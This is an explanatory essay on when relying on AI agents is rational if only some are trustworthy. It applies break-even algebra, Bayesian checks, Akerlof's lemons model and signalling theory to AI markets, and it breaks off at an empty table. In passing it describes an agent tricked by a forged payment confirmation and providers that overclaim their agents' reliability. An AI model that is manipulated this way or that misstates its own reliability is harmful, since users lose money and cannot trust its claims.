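# Relying on AI Systems When Only Some Can Be Verified as Trustworthy

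## When relying on an uncertain AI system is rational

AI agents are programs that use large language models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Many companies now sell them, and the agents sold for a given job often look much alike. Only some will do the job without harming the user, and the user can rarely inspect them well enough to tell which. Together they form a mixed pool, and the fraction of it that is trustworthy, written s, matters a great deal to anyone choosing from it.

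A woman wants an agent to sell her old bicycle online and find her a better one. Five agents offer this at similar prices and with similar descriptions. The one she chooses can affect her money, privacy and reputation, and in *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace for testing such agents, safety failures occurred even under ordinary instructions. Reading about the five would help her less than she might hope, because developers publish much less about safety than about what their agents can do, according to *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of deployed agents. A second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used products and found that key aspects of how companies develop and deploy them remain opaque.

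Suppose four of the five agents are safe, and the fifth will hand over the bicycle if a buyer sends a fake payment confirmation, a trick that already works on human sellers. She doesn't know which agent is unsafe. Should she use any of them?

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

If she hands over the sale, she relies on the agent, in the sense that she will be worse off if it fails. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match what people do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health advice from language models, takes this distinction between trust and reliance from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. It also cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. Lowering people's trust may just make them stop using the system, without helping them choose better.

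Philosophers usually think trust requires more than a favourable estimate. Most treat it as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, but they disagree about the factor. One common test is how a person may fittingly react when things go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that collapses under a vase. The owner relied on the shelf, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. The same entry reports Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". The woman is deciding whether to rely on the bicycle-selling program. She can leave open whether it is enough of an agent to betray anyone, because if it fails her, she loses the bicycle in either case.

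Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and a system can have it or lack it whether or not people trust it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthiness relative to a "contract", a particular behaviour that the user expects. An agent may be trustworthy about keeping a user's address private but unreliable at spotting forged payments. The paper calls trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system could in principle change the trust. Suppose a user trusts a program because its interface looks expensive. Good interfaces and good models may go together, since rich developers can afford both, but the trust is still unwarranted because the user would trust the program just as much if the model got worse behind the same interface.

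A verified system is one that has passed a check the user can see. Verification describes the evidence about a system, and that evidence is only as good as the check. For Jacovi and colleagues, relying on a test result means trusting the evaluation. The test cases have to resemble the user's own cases, conditions must not change much afterwards, and a good score has to imply the behaviour the user cares about. A pass can also become outdated. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes an agent that picks another agent from a public registry to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The chosen agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses which party indemnifies which. Testing the agent beforehand would help, but its provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement, and the earlier test result would then apply to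 a different system.

All four combinations can occur in the pool of bicycle agents:

| | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | A safe agent with a passed test on display | An equally safe agent whose small developer never paid for a test |
| **Untrustworthy** | A false pass: the test did not cover forged payments, or the developer changed the model later | An unsafe agent with nothing to show |

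She can see whether an agent has been verified, but what happens to her bicycle depends on whether it is trustworthy. An unverified agent may also be one that nobody has tested, which is a very different prospect from one that failed a test.

### The break-even share

Research on decision aids has mostly examined how users come to trust them and how trust affects reliance. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that this research offers much less guidance on whether a particular recommendation merits reliance. For a choice from a pool, the simplest answer is old and takes only a few lines of algebra.

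Let B be the gain from relying on a trustworthy system and L the loss from relying on an untrustworthy one, both measured against not relying at all. A user who picks at random from the pool gets B with probability s and loses L with probability 1 − s, so relying is worth on average

sB − (1 − s)L.

This is zero when s equals

s* = L / (L + B).

At this break-even share, relying and abstaining are equally good for the user. Relying is better above it and worse below it.

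The sociologist James Coleman states the same rule as a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture printed in a 1981/82 yearbook. A person should place trust if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L is the potential loss and G is the potential gain. In one of his cases, a Norwegian shipowner telephones a banker at Hambros in London on a Friday afternoon, and within minutes the banker has £200,000 paid to an Amsterdam shipyard without a contract. The banker knew how much he could lose, but the gain was future business, which nobody could price exactly. If that business was worth £2,000 to the bank (an invented figure), he had to be about 99% sure that the shipowner was trustworthy.

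The bicycle seller can do the same sum. Say a good agent saves her work worth 10.

- If a bad agent merely sells too cheaply and costs her 10, the break-even share is 10/20, or 50%.
- If it gives the bicycle away and costs her 40, the break-even share is 40/50, or 80%.
- If it has access to her bank account and can cost her 990, the break-even share is 990/1,000, or 99%.

If four out of five agents are safe, a user should clearly rely on one when 10 is at stake, could reasonably choose either option at 40, and clearly should not rely on one at 990. The proportion of systems that must be safe therefore depends on the stakes, and it can be consistent to rely on a system for one job and refuse it for another.

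The required share depends only on the ratio of L to B, so a skilled user may need a higher share than a beginner. Someone who sells bicycles for a living may gain 2 from an agent when a beginner would gain 10, because her alternative is better. If she could lose 40, she needs a share of about 95%.

A bad system may do harm only some of the time, so L is the average loss from relying on one. If an agent steals 5,000 on one sale in a hundred and earns its user 10 on each of the other ninety-nine, L is about 40. By this measure, relying on the agent is as bad as a certain loss of 40, though many people would not see the two as equal. Coleman restricts his rule to people who neither avoid nor seek risk. If losing 990 would mean missing the rent, L should be larger than 990 to reflect that harm.

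### What an imperfect check adds

Coleman also explains why people go looking for information before they commit themselves: they want to move their estimate as far as they can from the point at which the decision could go either way. A check on AI systems can do this even if it makes mistakes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the move. Let a be the fraction of trustworthy systems that pass the check, and f the fraction of untrustworthy ones that pass, which is the false-pass rate. The chance that a system with a pass is trustworthy is then

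sa / (sa + (1 − s)f).

Suppose that 95% of trustworthy agents and 20% of untrustworthy ones pass the check, and that the seller has 40 to lose, so she needs to be 80% sure that an agent is trustworthy. In a pool of 100 agents, 46 of them trustworthy, about 44 trustworthy agents and 11 untrustworthy ones pass, so about 80% of those that pass are trustworthy. If she uses only agents that pass, the check lowers the share of trustworthy agents she needs in the pool from 80% to about 46%.

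Relying on an unchecked system is rational when the odds of picking a trustworthy one, s/(1 − s), are at least L/B. If the system has passed a check, those initial odds must be at least (L/B) × (f/a). The table gives the minimum share of trustworthy systems that a pool needs before the check, assuming that 95% of trustworthy systems pass and the gain is 10.

| False-pass rate | Loss of 10 | Loss of 40 | Loss of 990 |
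|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 34% | 68% | 98% |
| 20% | 17% | 46% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 51% |

The false-pass rate does nearly all the work. If the check improved until every trustworthy agent passed, the 46% would fall only to 44%. If the false-pass rate halved, from 20% to 10%, it would fall to about 30%. At high stakes even a fairly strict check buys little: with 990 to lose and one bad system in twenty slipping through, the pool still has to be 84% trustworthy to begin with. And a check that bad systems pass as often as good ones leaves the user exactly where she was, however official the badge looks. (A low pass rate for good systems does matter in another way, since it shuts out systems that people could have used.)

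*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to value such a check. It compares what a rational decision-maker can expect from prior beliefs alone with what she can expect after seeing a signal. The difference is the most that the signal can add. The paper's decision-maker chooses case by case between her own judgement and an AI recommendation, but the same comparison applies to checking agents. Suppose 60% of a pool is trustworthy, and relying on an agent gains 10 if it is trustworthy and loses 40 if it is not. Without a check, she should abstain and gets nothing. A check that passes 95% of trustworthy agents and 20% of the others would pass 57 good agents and 8 bad ones in every hundred. Relying on all of them would gain 570 and lose 320, leaving 250, or 2.5 for each agent in the pool. She should pay no more than that per agent for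 the checking.

Guo and colleagues define a person's level of reliance as the probability that she follows the AI recommendation when it differs from her own. They then distinguish between losing out by relying at the wrong rate and losing out by relying at the right rate in the wrong cases. In the same pool, someone who relied on 65 agents picked at random would have the same rate of reliance as the user who relied on the 65 that passed the check, but she would expect to lose 650 rather than gain 250.

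### When the share is unknown

So far we have assumed the seller knows that four agents in five are safe, but in practice she would be guessing. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) notes that simple technical systems often have to start from a 50–50 guess about whether another party is trustworthy and adjust it later. The political theorist Russell Hardin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes rational trust in people as a rough estimate that one corrects when new evidence comes in. A 50–50 guess is just enough to justify reliance when the possible loss equals the possible gain, but it is far from enough when the seller could lose 40.

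If someone is making a single choice and cares only about the average result, only her expected share matters, because the value of relying rises linearly with s. If she thinks the share is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, she should act as she would if she knew it was 80%. The same is true if she thinks it is equally likely to be 60% or 100%.

The break-even share is lower when she can use the agent repeatedly, because the first sale also shows her whether it is trustworthy. Suppose she has n bicycles to sell, and an untrustworthy agent does its damage on the first sale, after which she stops using it and sells the rest herself. A good agent earns her nB and a bad one costs her L once, so the break-even share becomes L/(L + nB). With ten bicycles and a loss of 40, it falls from 80% to about 29%. It can therefore make sense to try an agent that wouldn't be worth using for a single sale.

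This depends heavily on her noticing the damage. If the agent leaks something in every sale and she never finds out, the losses multiply along with the gains and the break-even share goes back to 80%. The size of the first loss also matters. If it is 990, ten sales lower the break-even share only to 91%, and a user ruined by that loss can't make further sales and benefit from what she learned. Her earlier trials also become much less informative if the provider swaps the model halfway through.

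Many people also dislike not knowing the odds. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not, and Fairley applies this distinction to decisions to trust other people. In experiments with a trust game, *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* (2018) found that people more averse to ambiguity trusted less, and that people with more optimistic views of others' trustworthiness trusted more.

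A given degree of caution raises the threshold by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the seller thinks the share is between 70% and 90% but will not assign probabilities within that range. If she goes by the worst case, she acts as though the share were 70%. With 40 to lose, she needs at least 80%, so she abstains, and she would accept only a range that starts at 80% or higher. A milder rule gives the worst case three quarters of the weight and the best case one quarter. She then acts as though the share were 75%, and would go ahead only if a range of the same width were centred on at least 85%.

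That caution is common, but decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational. It seems easiest to defend where no one could justify a particular estimate. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), which is about agents that negotiate over buildings on behalf of tenants and owners, calls this condition deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on probabilities for the futures that matter to them. An agent there may meet others from vendors it has never dealt with, running models whose origin it cannot inspect. If it has no defensible expectation about them, the advice to use its expected share is not much help.

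### Good decisions with bad results

"Rational" here means best given the user's evidence, which is not the same as safe. If nine in ten agents are trustworthy and the user stands to lose 40, she should go ahead. If a thousand people in her position do so, about a hundred will lose their bicycles, though the group as a whole will still come out 5,000 ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy, so the hundred people's trust was justified but not well-grounded.

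Accepting an AI system's answers unchecked can be rational even when some are wrong, so bad results don't necessarily mean that a user relied on it too much. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes a case in which an AI system is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best policy available. A measure of overreliance that adds up the bad answers a user accepts, counting a partly right answer as half a bad one, still comes to 0.15 for a user who follows this policy and has made no mistake.

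### A threshold is not yet a collapse

The break-even share applies to one user facing a fixed pool of agents. If 75% of the agents are trustworthy and she needs 80%, she uses none of them, even though three in four would have served her well. The pool is unchanged, so she would come back if she had a better way to check agents or a smaller task. Users also differ in how much they stand to lose, so they would not all leave at once if the trustworthy share fell by a few points.

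The more serious kind of collapse occurs only if users' withdrawal makes the pool itself worse. Coleman describes part of this mechanism. A trusted party often needs the resources that trust brings in, as a bank needs deposits, so people who withdraw can cause the failure they feared. In a market for AI systems, good suppliers may leave when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. The share of trustworthy systems then falls below more users' thresholds, and those users' departure can lower it further.

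Feedback can also occur through users' habits, even when the AI systems stay the same. In Biswas's simulations, people can solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive, people checked less and the overreliance measure rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, with no change in the quality of the AI.

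## How hidden quality can make a market for AI systems collapse

A market can lose its good suppliers even when nobody wants them to leave. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this happens with used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its account of the work behind Akerlof's Nobel prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

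Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is a lemon. After driving it for a year she has a good idea, but potential buyers do not. Because they cannot tell good used cars from lemons, both sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. That price is more than a lemon is worth and less than a good car is worth, so people with lemons are keen to sell and people with good cars tend to keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. Economists call this process adverse selection.

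Akerlof then shows that the process can continue until no cars are sold. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values her car at its quality, x, and buyers value it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than p to them. The average quality on sale is therefore p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys.

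Long (2023), in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, goes through similar reasoning round by round. With Akerlof's numbers, buyers would pay 1.5 if every car were on sale. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw. Buyers then offer 1.125, and after another round about 0.84. Each offer is three quarters of the one before, so offers shrink towards zero. If everyone could see quality, all the cars would change hands, at an average gain of half a unit each. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

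### An AI market with two thresholds

Say that a safe AI system is worth 100 to a user and an unsafe one costs her 50. Supplying a safe system costs 60 per user, because the developer has to test and monitor it, and supplying an unsafe one costs 10. Users cannot tell them apart, and there are enough users to bid the price up to the most they would pay. If a share s of the pool is safe, that is

100s − 50(1 − s) = 150s − 50.

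This is above zero once s exceeds 33%, so someone who gets the system free breaks even at that share. But safe suppliers stay only if the price covers their cost of 60. That requires 150s − 50 to be at least 60, so s must be at least 73%.

If 70% of the systems in a pool are safe, users would pay 55 for one. At that price, suppliers of unsafe systems make a good profit, but suppliers of safe systems lose 5 on every user and leave. Only unsafe systems remain, and the market empties because nobody will pay anything for them. Yet supplying the original pool would have cost an average of 45 per system, 10 less than users would have paid.

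The supply-side threshold is the higher one because users at their break-even share are only just willing to take a system for nothing. A supplier with costs needs them to be more than just willing. If c is the cost of supplying a safe system, and B and L are the user's gain and loss as before, the pool needs a safe share of at least

(L + c) / (L + B).

That exceeds the break-even share, L/(L + B), by c/(L + B), or 40 percentage points here. The user's own calculation gives the same share. If she pays 60, she gains 40 from a safe system and loses 110 from an unsafe one, so she breaks even when 110/150 of the pool is safe. As c approaches 100, the pool has to be almost entirely safe.

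A 73% share of safe suppliers is enough only if the price rises to the most that users would pay. If competition keeps the price lower, the share must be higher. Even a pool that could be 80% safe may never form if users expect every system to be unsafe. They then offer nothing, safe suppliers stay away, and the few systems that do appear are unsafe, as users expected.

A market collapse isn't always worse than selling every system. In a pool where half the systems are safe, users value the average system at 25, but it costs 35 to supply, so selling the whole pool would destroy value. People would still gain a lot if somebody could identify the safe half.

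### When the argument applies

When users cannot observe quality, all suppliers must sell at the same price. A safe supplier could ask for 80, but so could an unsafe one, so users could not tell from the price which was safe. Guarantees and certificates can help users distinguish them if unsafe suppliers cannot copy them cheaply.

In Akerlof's model, sellers also know more than buyers. When he assumes instead that neither side can judge individual cars, trade goes ahead, because owners of good cars have no reason to withhold them. AI developers are sometimes in this position, because they don't know how their own systems will behave. But a developer that spends 60 on a careful system still has reason to leave the market at a price of 55, even if it isn't sure the system is safe, because it knows the price doesn't cover what it spent.

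Hidden quality drives out safe systems before unsafe ones only if safe systems cost more to supply. If both kinds cost 60, a price of 55 drives them out together and the safe share stays at 70%. The market still closes, but only because the average system is worth less than it costs. The extra cost of safety will vary. Extra testing is an expense that users mostly cannot see, whereas a system that follows instructions more exactly may be both safer and easier to sell.

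A developer can pay for a round of safety tests once and spread the cost over all its users, whereas someone who sells a used car gives up that car. If the tests cost 5,000, that comes to 50 per user with 100 users and 100 per user with 50. Safety therefore becomes more expensive for the remaining users as others leave, which speeds up a collapse. For a company with a million users, the same cost is trivial.

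Finally, buyers in the basic model cannot punish a seller who cheated them or go back to one who didn't. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a simulated market for AI systems, where users see a system's quality after using it, but the market is so large that this barely helps with their next choice. This assumption fits someone picking from hundreds of unfamiliar agents much better than someone who uses the same assistant every day.

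### What softens a collapse

In the example, all safe suppliers have the same costs, so they all leave at once. If half of them could supply a safe system for 30, only the other half would leave the 70% safe pool at a price of 55. That would leave 35 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones out of every hundred originally on offer. Users would pay about 31 for a system from this smaller pool, just enough to keep the cheaper safe suppliers in business. The market would survive, but only 54% of the systems in it would be safe.

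Users differ as well. The table keeps the gain from a safe system at 100 and varies what an unsafe one costs the user.

| Loss from an unsafe system | Safe share at which she would use it free | Safe share at which she would pay 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 64% |
| 50 | 33% | 73% |
| 200 | 67% | 87% |
| 900 | 90% | 96% |

If the share of safe systems fell from 97% to 65%, users with 900 at stake would stop paying first, and users with 10 at stake would still be paying at 65%. Safe suppliers who could survive on these low-stakes users would stay. So the market may fail for medical or financial work while systems that draft birthday messages still sell well, and the people who care most about safety would lose access first.

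Many AI systems are free to the user or bundled with a phone or an office package. Users will then accept a safe share as low as the one in the middle column, and the developer recovers its costs from advertising or from the rest of the package. This keeps the market open but doesn't reward safety. A developer that gets the same income per user either way still saves 50 by supplying the unsafe system, so the likely danger is an active market full of unsafe systems.

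Large providers have reputations to protect. Akerlof points out that a brand lets customers retaliate by not buying again, and that chain restaurants do well on American highways, where most customers are from out of town. How well this works depends on how often people notice a problem. If a company saves 50 by cutting corners on a user, and she has a one in ten chance of noticing and leaving, her future business must be worth more than 500 to deter the company. Akerlof also notes a drawback of brands, which is that the institutions that solve the quality problem tend to be big and can concentrate power. A small developer may have an equally safe system, but without a known brand, users can't distinguish it from other unknown developers.

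The model does not show that the market for AI systems is collapsing, since there are many ways to avoid a collapse. The 73% comes from invented values, and replacing them with real ones would require knowing the share of systems that are safe, the extra cost of safety and how much users stand to lose. Akerlof said he chose the car market because it was easy to understand, rather than for its realism.

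A thin market is weak evidence of adverse selection by itself. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey of American families in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Adverse selection could explain the drop, since older people who expect to need care are the most eager to buy insurance, which pushes premiums up until healthier people stop buying it. But he also notes that most medical insurance was group insurance, which generally went to people healthy enough to have a job. Retirement could therefore explain much of the drop without rising premiums driving healthier people out. Low use of AI agents would be just as ambiguous, because people also avoid products that they correctly believe to be bad.

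Creane and Jeitschko raise the opposite puzzle of how a market with hidden quality gets started if bad products drive out good ones. In their model, buyers can see that a seller has invested to enter the market, but not the quality of what it then offers. In Akerlof's model, the cars already exist and their owners decide only whether to sell them. AI developers also decide whether to build a system and how much care to take, so hidden quality may do damage by keeping safe systems from being built, which would be very hard to observe.

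### Quality that stays hidden after use

Buyers can judge some goods before they pay, as with the colour of a coat. Economists use the term experience goods for those that buyers can judge only by using them, such as meals, and credence goods for those whose quality stays unclear even after use. Car repairs are a standard example of credence goods, because a driver whose car now runs well may never learn whether it needed the new part.

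*AI as a Credence Good*, a theoretical preprint from March 2026, argues that many AI services belong at least partly in this last group, because price, speed and interface are usually visible but the risk of errors and the cost of their consequences often aren't, even after use. For example, if the bicycle seller's agent hands the bicycle to someone with a forged payment confirmation, she will find out when no money arrives. But if it accepts 80 when another buyer would have paid 120, she may think it did well.

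Hidden failures make it harder for customers to learn from experience, which brands and repeat custom depend on. Suppose a customer initially thinks an agent is 50% likely to be safe, and safe agents never cause trouble. If an unsafe agent fails visibly in half of its uses, five uses without a visible problem raise her estimate to 97%. If it fails visibly in one use out of fifty, she needs fifty such uses to reach 73%. If its failures never show, her estimate should stay at 50% even after a thousand good experiences, although she will probably feel much more confident. The company's incentive to make its agent safe also weakens. When users notice one failure in a hundred, a customer's future business has to be worth more than 5,000 to outweigh a saving of 50.

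In the preprint's model, two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality system. A high-quality firm can pay for a credible certificate, but only some users can understand it. For some combinations of costs and user understanding, the only stable outcome is that both firms sell low quality, even though people would be better off if one of them sold high quality. The preprint calls this range of conditions a quality trap. The outcome is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which users cannot tell suppliers apart by their actions. Unlike in Akerlof's market, trade continues, so the problem would not show up in counts of users or sales.

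### Judged by the group's record

Users who cannot assess a developer often judge it by what they have heard about AI companies in general. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how such a shared reputation forms and why it can be hard to repair. Its main case is corruption, but the same structure applies to AI developers.

He assumes that some people never cheat, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it benefits them. Customers may not hear about a person's past cheating, so a clean record is only partial evidence. They therefore also judge the person by what they know about the whole group.

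Suppose that 40% of developers never cheat, 10% always do and 50% are opportunists, and that half of those who have cheated still have clean records. If the opportunists behave well, about 95% of the developers with clean records are trustworthy. If the opportunists cheat, only 57% are. Users who need at least a 73% chance that a developer is trustworthy will rely on one with a clean record in the first case but not in the second. If customers are valuable enough, the opportunists' behaviour makes sense in both cases, because a clean record is worth protecting only when it brings business. The same population can therefore settle into a trusting state or a distrustful one. Both are possible only when users have a moderate amount of information about past behaviour. If they learned almost nothing, good conduct would never be worthwhile, and if they learned almost everything, a developer could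 earn trust whatever the others had done.

Tirole then considers a single period in which cheating is so profitable that everyone does it. The opportunists who cheated now have less reputation to protect, so they go on cheating. Customers cannot tell newcomers from old cheats whose record hasn't come out, so they distrust both. If the newcomers expect this distrust to last long enough, they cheat as well, and the next generation faces the same distrust. The group then never recovers, even after everyone involved in the "original sin" has gone. A one-period crackdown reduces cheating only during that period.

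Tirole calls the failed crackdown an example and does not prove that trust is generally easier to lose than to regain. The permanent damage also depends on customers not knowing how many chances to cheat someone has had. Users can often look up when an AI company was founded, so a new one might escape some of the blame for an earlier scandal. But a discredited company can start again under a new name, which gives users a reason to distrust new names.

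He applies the same idea inside a firm. Buyers see only the average quality of what the firm makes, while the firm catches some careless workers and dismisses them. A good reputation lets the firm charge more and makes each job worth keeping. Once that reputation is lost, prices fall, the jobs are worth less, and the threat of dismissal no longer deters carelessness, so quality stays low. A company whose separate teams all release AI agents under one brand could have this problem.

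### Minimum standards

If bad systems drag down average quality, a government could ban them by setting a minimum standard. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland found that such standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not generally the best conceivable solution.

A standard can save the market without keeping out every unsafe system, but the cost of complying makes this harder. In a pool of 50 safe and 50 unsafe systems, if a safe system costs 60 to supply, safe suppliers need the pool to be 73% safe, so a standard would have to keep out 32 of the unsafe systems. If complying costs each safe supplier another 15, the required share rises to 83%, and the standard has to keep out 40. If complying costs more than 40, a safe system costs more to supply than it is worth to the user, and no standard can save the market, however strictly the government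 enforces it.

A ban also removes cheap systems that some people would have been content with. Someone who wants help writing limericks loses little if the program is unreliable. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the article, Leland concedes that certification would probably work better than licensing. One reason is that such a person could still buy the uncertified product. *AI as a Credence Good* similarly describes minimum standards as direct but blunt.

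In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger reworked Leland's analysis. He agreed that hidden quality generally creates a lemons problem, but concluded that this alone doesn't justify a minimum standard. Using different assumptions about suppliers' costs, he also found that quality isn't always too low without one. A regulator would therefore need to know something about the costs of safe AI systems before setting a standard, and would also need a test to identify which systems meet it.

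Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Established suppliers gain when a demanding rule keeps competitors out, at their customers' expense. An FTC report on licensing estimated that restrictions on the use of dental auxiliaries, the assistants who can do part of a dentist's work, cost American consumers about $700 million.

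## How certificates and costly signals move the threshold

A certificate lets users tell a safe supplier from the others and, unlike a ban, leaves unapproved systems on sale. In the AI market described above, a safe system is worth 100 to a user and costs 60 to supply, and safe suppliers leave unless at least 73% of the pool is safe. A supplier who can prove that its system is safe can charge up to 100 for it, however bad the other systems are. If the proof costs less than 40 per user, that supplier can stay in business even when only 5% of the pool is safe.

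An unsafe supplier would profit even more from the same certificate. Its system costs 10 to supply, so at a price of 100 it would make 90 per user, while the safe supplier makes 40 before paying for the certificate. The certificate therefore helps only if something keeps unsafe suppliers from getting it.

### Why a signal must cost bad types more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an employer can use an applicant's education to judge her future productivity, which the employer cannot see directly. Education can reveal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people need less money, time or effort to acquire it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would respond to the same wage offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing.

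In his example, each worker in one group produces 1 and each worker in the other produces 2. An amount y of education costs a worker y in the first group and y/2 in the second. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Meeting it costs a less productive worker y*, so she stays away if y* is above 1. A more productive worker goes ahead if y* is below 2, because it costs her only half as much. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups, and the employer keeps finding that the rule works. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which good and bad types behave differently enough for others to tell them apart.

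An education requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each productive worker 0.95 instead of 0.55. Signalling can even leave every worker worse off. Suppose three quarters of the workers are productive. Without signals, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With signals, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education. A productive worker can't avoid this loss by skipping the education, because the employer would then take her for an unproductive one. Certificates for AI systems have a benefit missing from this example, since they can help users identify and avoid harmful systems, but any cost beyond what a certificate needs to work is still wasted.

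### AI agents that advertise their own skills

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* applies the same reasoning to AI agents that hire other agents. These agents find each other through shared formats such as the Agent2Agent protocol, in which an agent publishes a card listing its skills. The card has no field for how often the agent completes tasks correctly, so reliable and unreliable agents can publish identical cards.

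The paper's model has two types of provider, and each provider knows its own type. A reliable provider's agent succeeds with probability r_H, and an unreliable provider's agent succeeds with the lower probability r_L. A provider earns more when callers think it is reliable than when they think it is unreliable, through extra work or higher fees. This difference, g, is the gain from passing as reliable.

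If advertising is free and nobody checks it, callers can't use it to tell reliable providers from unreliable ones. If one wording earned more trust than another, every provider would switch to it to earn more, and it would no longer indicate reliability. The only stable outcome is pooling, where callers treat every provider as average. If reliability costs money to build, nobody builds it, because callers would not trust a provider any more for doing so. Reliable providers then disappear from the market even if none of them could earn more elsewhere.

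The model then adds a credential that costs a reliable provider c_H and an unreliable one c more than that. The types separate only if two conditions hold:

- c_H is no more than g, so that reliable providers want the credential.
- c_H + c is more than g, so that unreliable providers do not.

If the credential costs a reliable provider nothing, the second condition becomes c > g, meaning that sustaining an overclaim must cost more than the overclaim gains. Meeting the condition also restores the incentive to improve. For example, if g is 30 and the credential costs a reliable provider 5, a provider should be willing to spend up to 25 to become reliable.

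These results are proofs about an assumed market, and the paper contains no new measurements. In its small simulation, agents succeed either 55% or 92% of the time. Without credentials, investment in reliability falls to almost nothing within a few rounds, but the market recovers sharply once c exceeds g. The simulation uses no language model and follows the rules of the theorems, so it illustrates the theorems but does not test them. It also can't show how large c or g would be for real agents.

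The model is also in some tension with the problem that motivates it. The paper's main concern is agents that are confidently wrong, and it stresses that their overclaims are often honest mistakes. In the model, however, providers know their own type and overclaim when they benefit from it. A provider that wrongly believes in its agent won't be deterred by the cost of faking, because it doesn't think it is faking. In that case, only a test that the agent fails can protect the user.

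### How an imperfect test can separate

Such a test can also deter providers who do know their type, even if it makes mistakes. The earlier check passes 95% of trustworthy systems and 20% of untrustworthy ones. Suppose a pass is worth 30 to a developer, attempts are independent, and developers can hide failures and try again. An attempt is then worth 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 to the developer of a trustworthy system and 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the developer of an untrustworthy one.

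If the fee is 10, only the first developer applies, so every system with a certificate is trustworthy. If the fee is 3, the second developer keeps trying until its system passes, and eventually a certificate no longer shows whether a system is trustworthy. A check with a 20% false-pass rate can therefore be perfect or worthless, depending on the fee. The right fee also depends on the size of the business. A pass is worth far more to a company with a million users than to one with a hundred, so a fee that deters the small company may not deter the large one.

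A penalty for failing has the same effect at a lower cost. With no fee, a penalty of 8 per failure would cost the untrustworthy developer 6.4 per attempt on average, which is more than the attempt is worth, and the trustworthy developer only 0.4. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, draw similar advice from management research: failing an assessment should carry a large penalty, but the assessment itself should not be so burdensome that it deters good applicants. Publishing failures would be one such penalty.

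Reputation can also add to c, and the agent-market paper gives a rough formula for the future business that an overclaimer loses. If callers have a 10% chance of catching an overclaim in each period, the loss exceeds the gain from overclaiming only for a provider that values next period's income at more than 91% of this period's. A provider that can drop its name and register again loses much less.

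### What partial certification does to everyone else

Certificates also change how much users should trust the systems without one. Suppose 60 of 100 systems are trustworthy and users' break-even share is 50%. Before any certification, users should rely on a system picked at random. If a certifier then approves 30 of the trustworthy systems and no others, only 30 of the remaining 70 (43%) are trustworthy. Users should then stop relying on any of the 70, including the 30 trustworthy ones, even though the systems themselves haven't changed.

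The users still come out ahead. If a trustworthy system gains its user 1, an untrustworthy one costs her 1, and each system serves one user, then relying on all 100 was worth 60 − 40 = 20. Relying on the 30 certified systems is worth 30. (The gain would be larger if the certified systems could also take on the users who leave the others, which is often possible with software.)

More generally, if s is the trustworthy share of the whole pool and v is the fraction of trustworthy systems that have a certificate, the trustworthy share among the unverified systems is

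s(1 − v) / (1 − sv).

This falls to the break-even share s* when v reaches

v* = (s − s*) / (s(1 − s*)).

In the example, v* is 0.1/0.3, or one third. Once 20 of the 60 trustworthy systems have certificates, the unverified ones are exactly at break-even, and one more certificate pushes them below it. The table gives v* for other pools.

| Trustworthy share of the whole pool | Break-even share 20% | Break-even share 50% | Break-even share 75% |
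|---|---|---|---|
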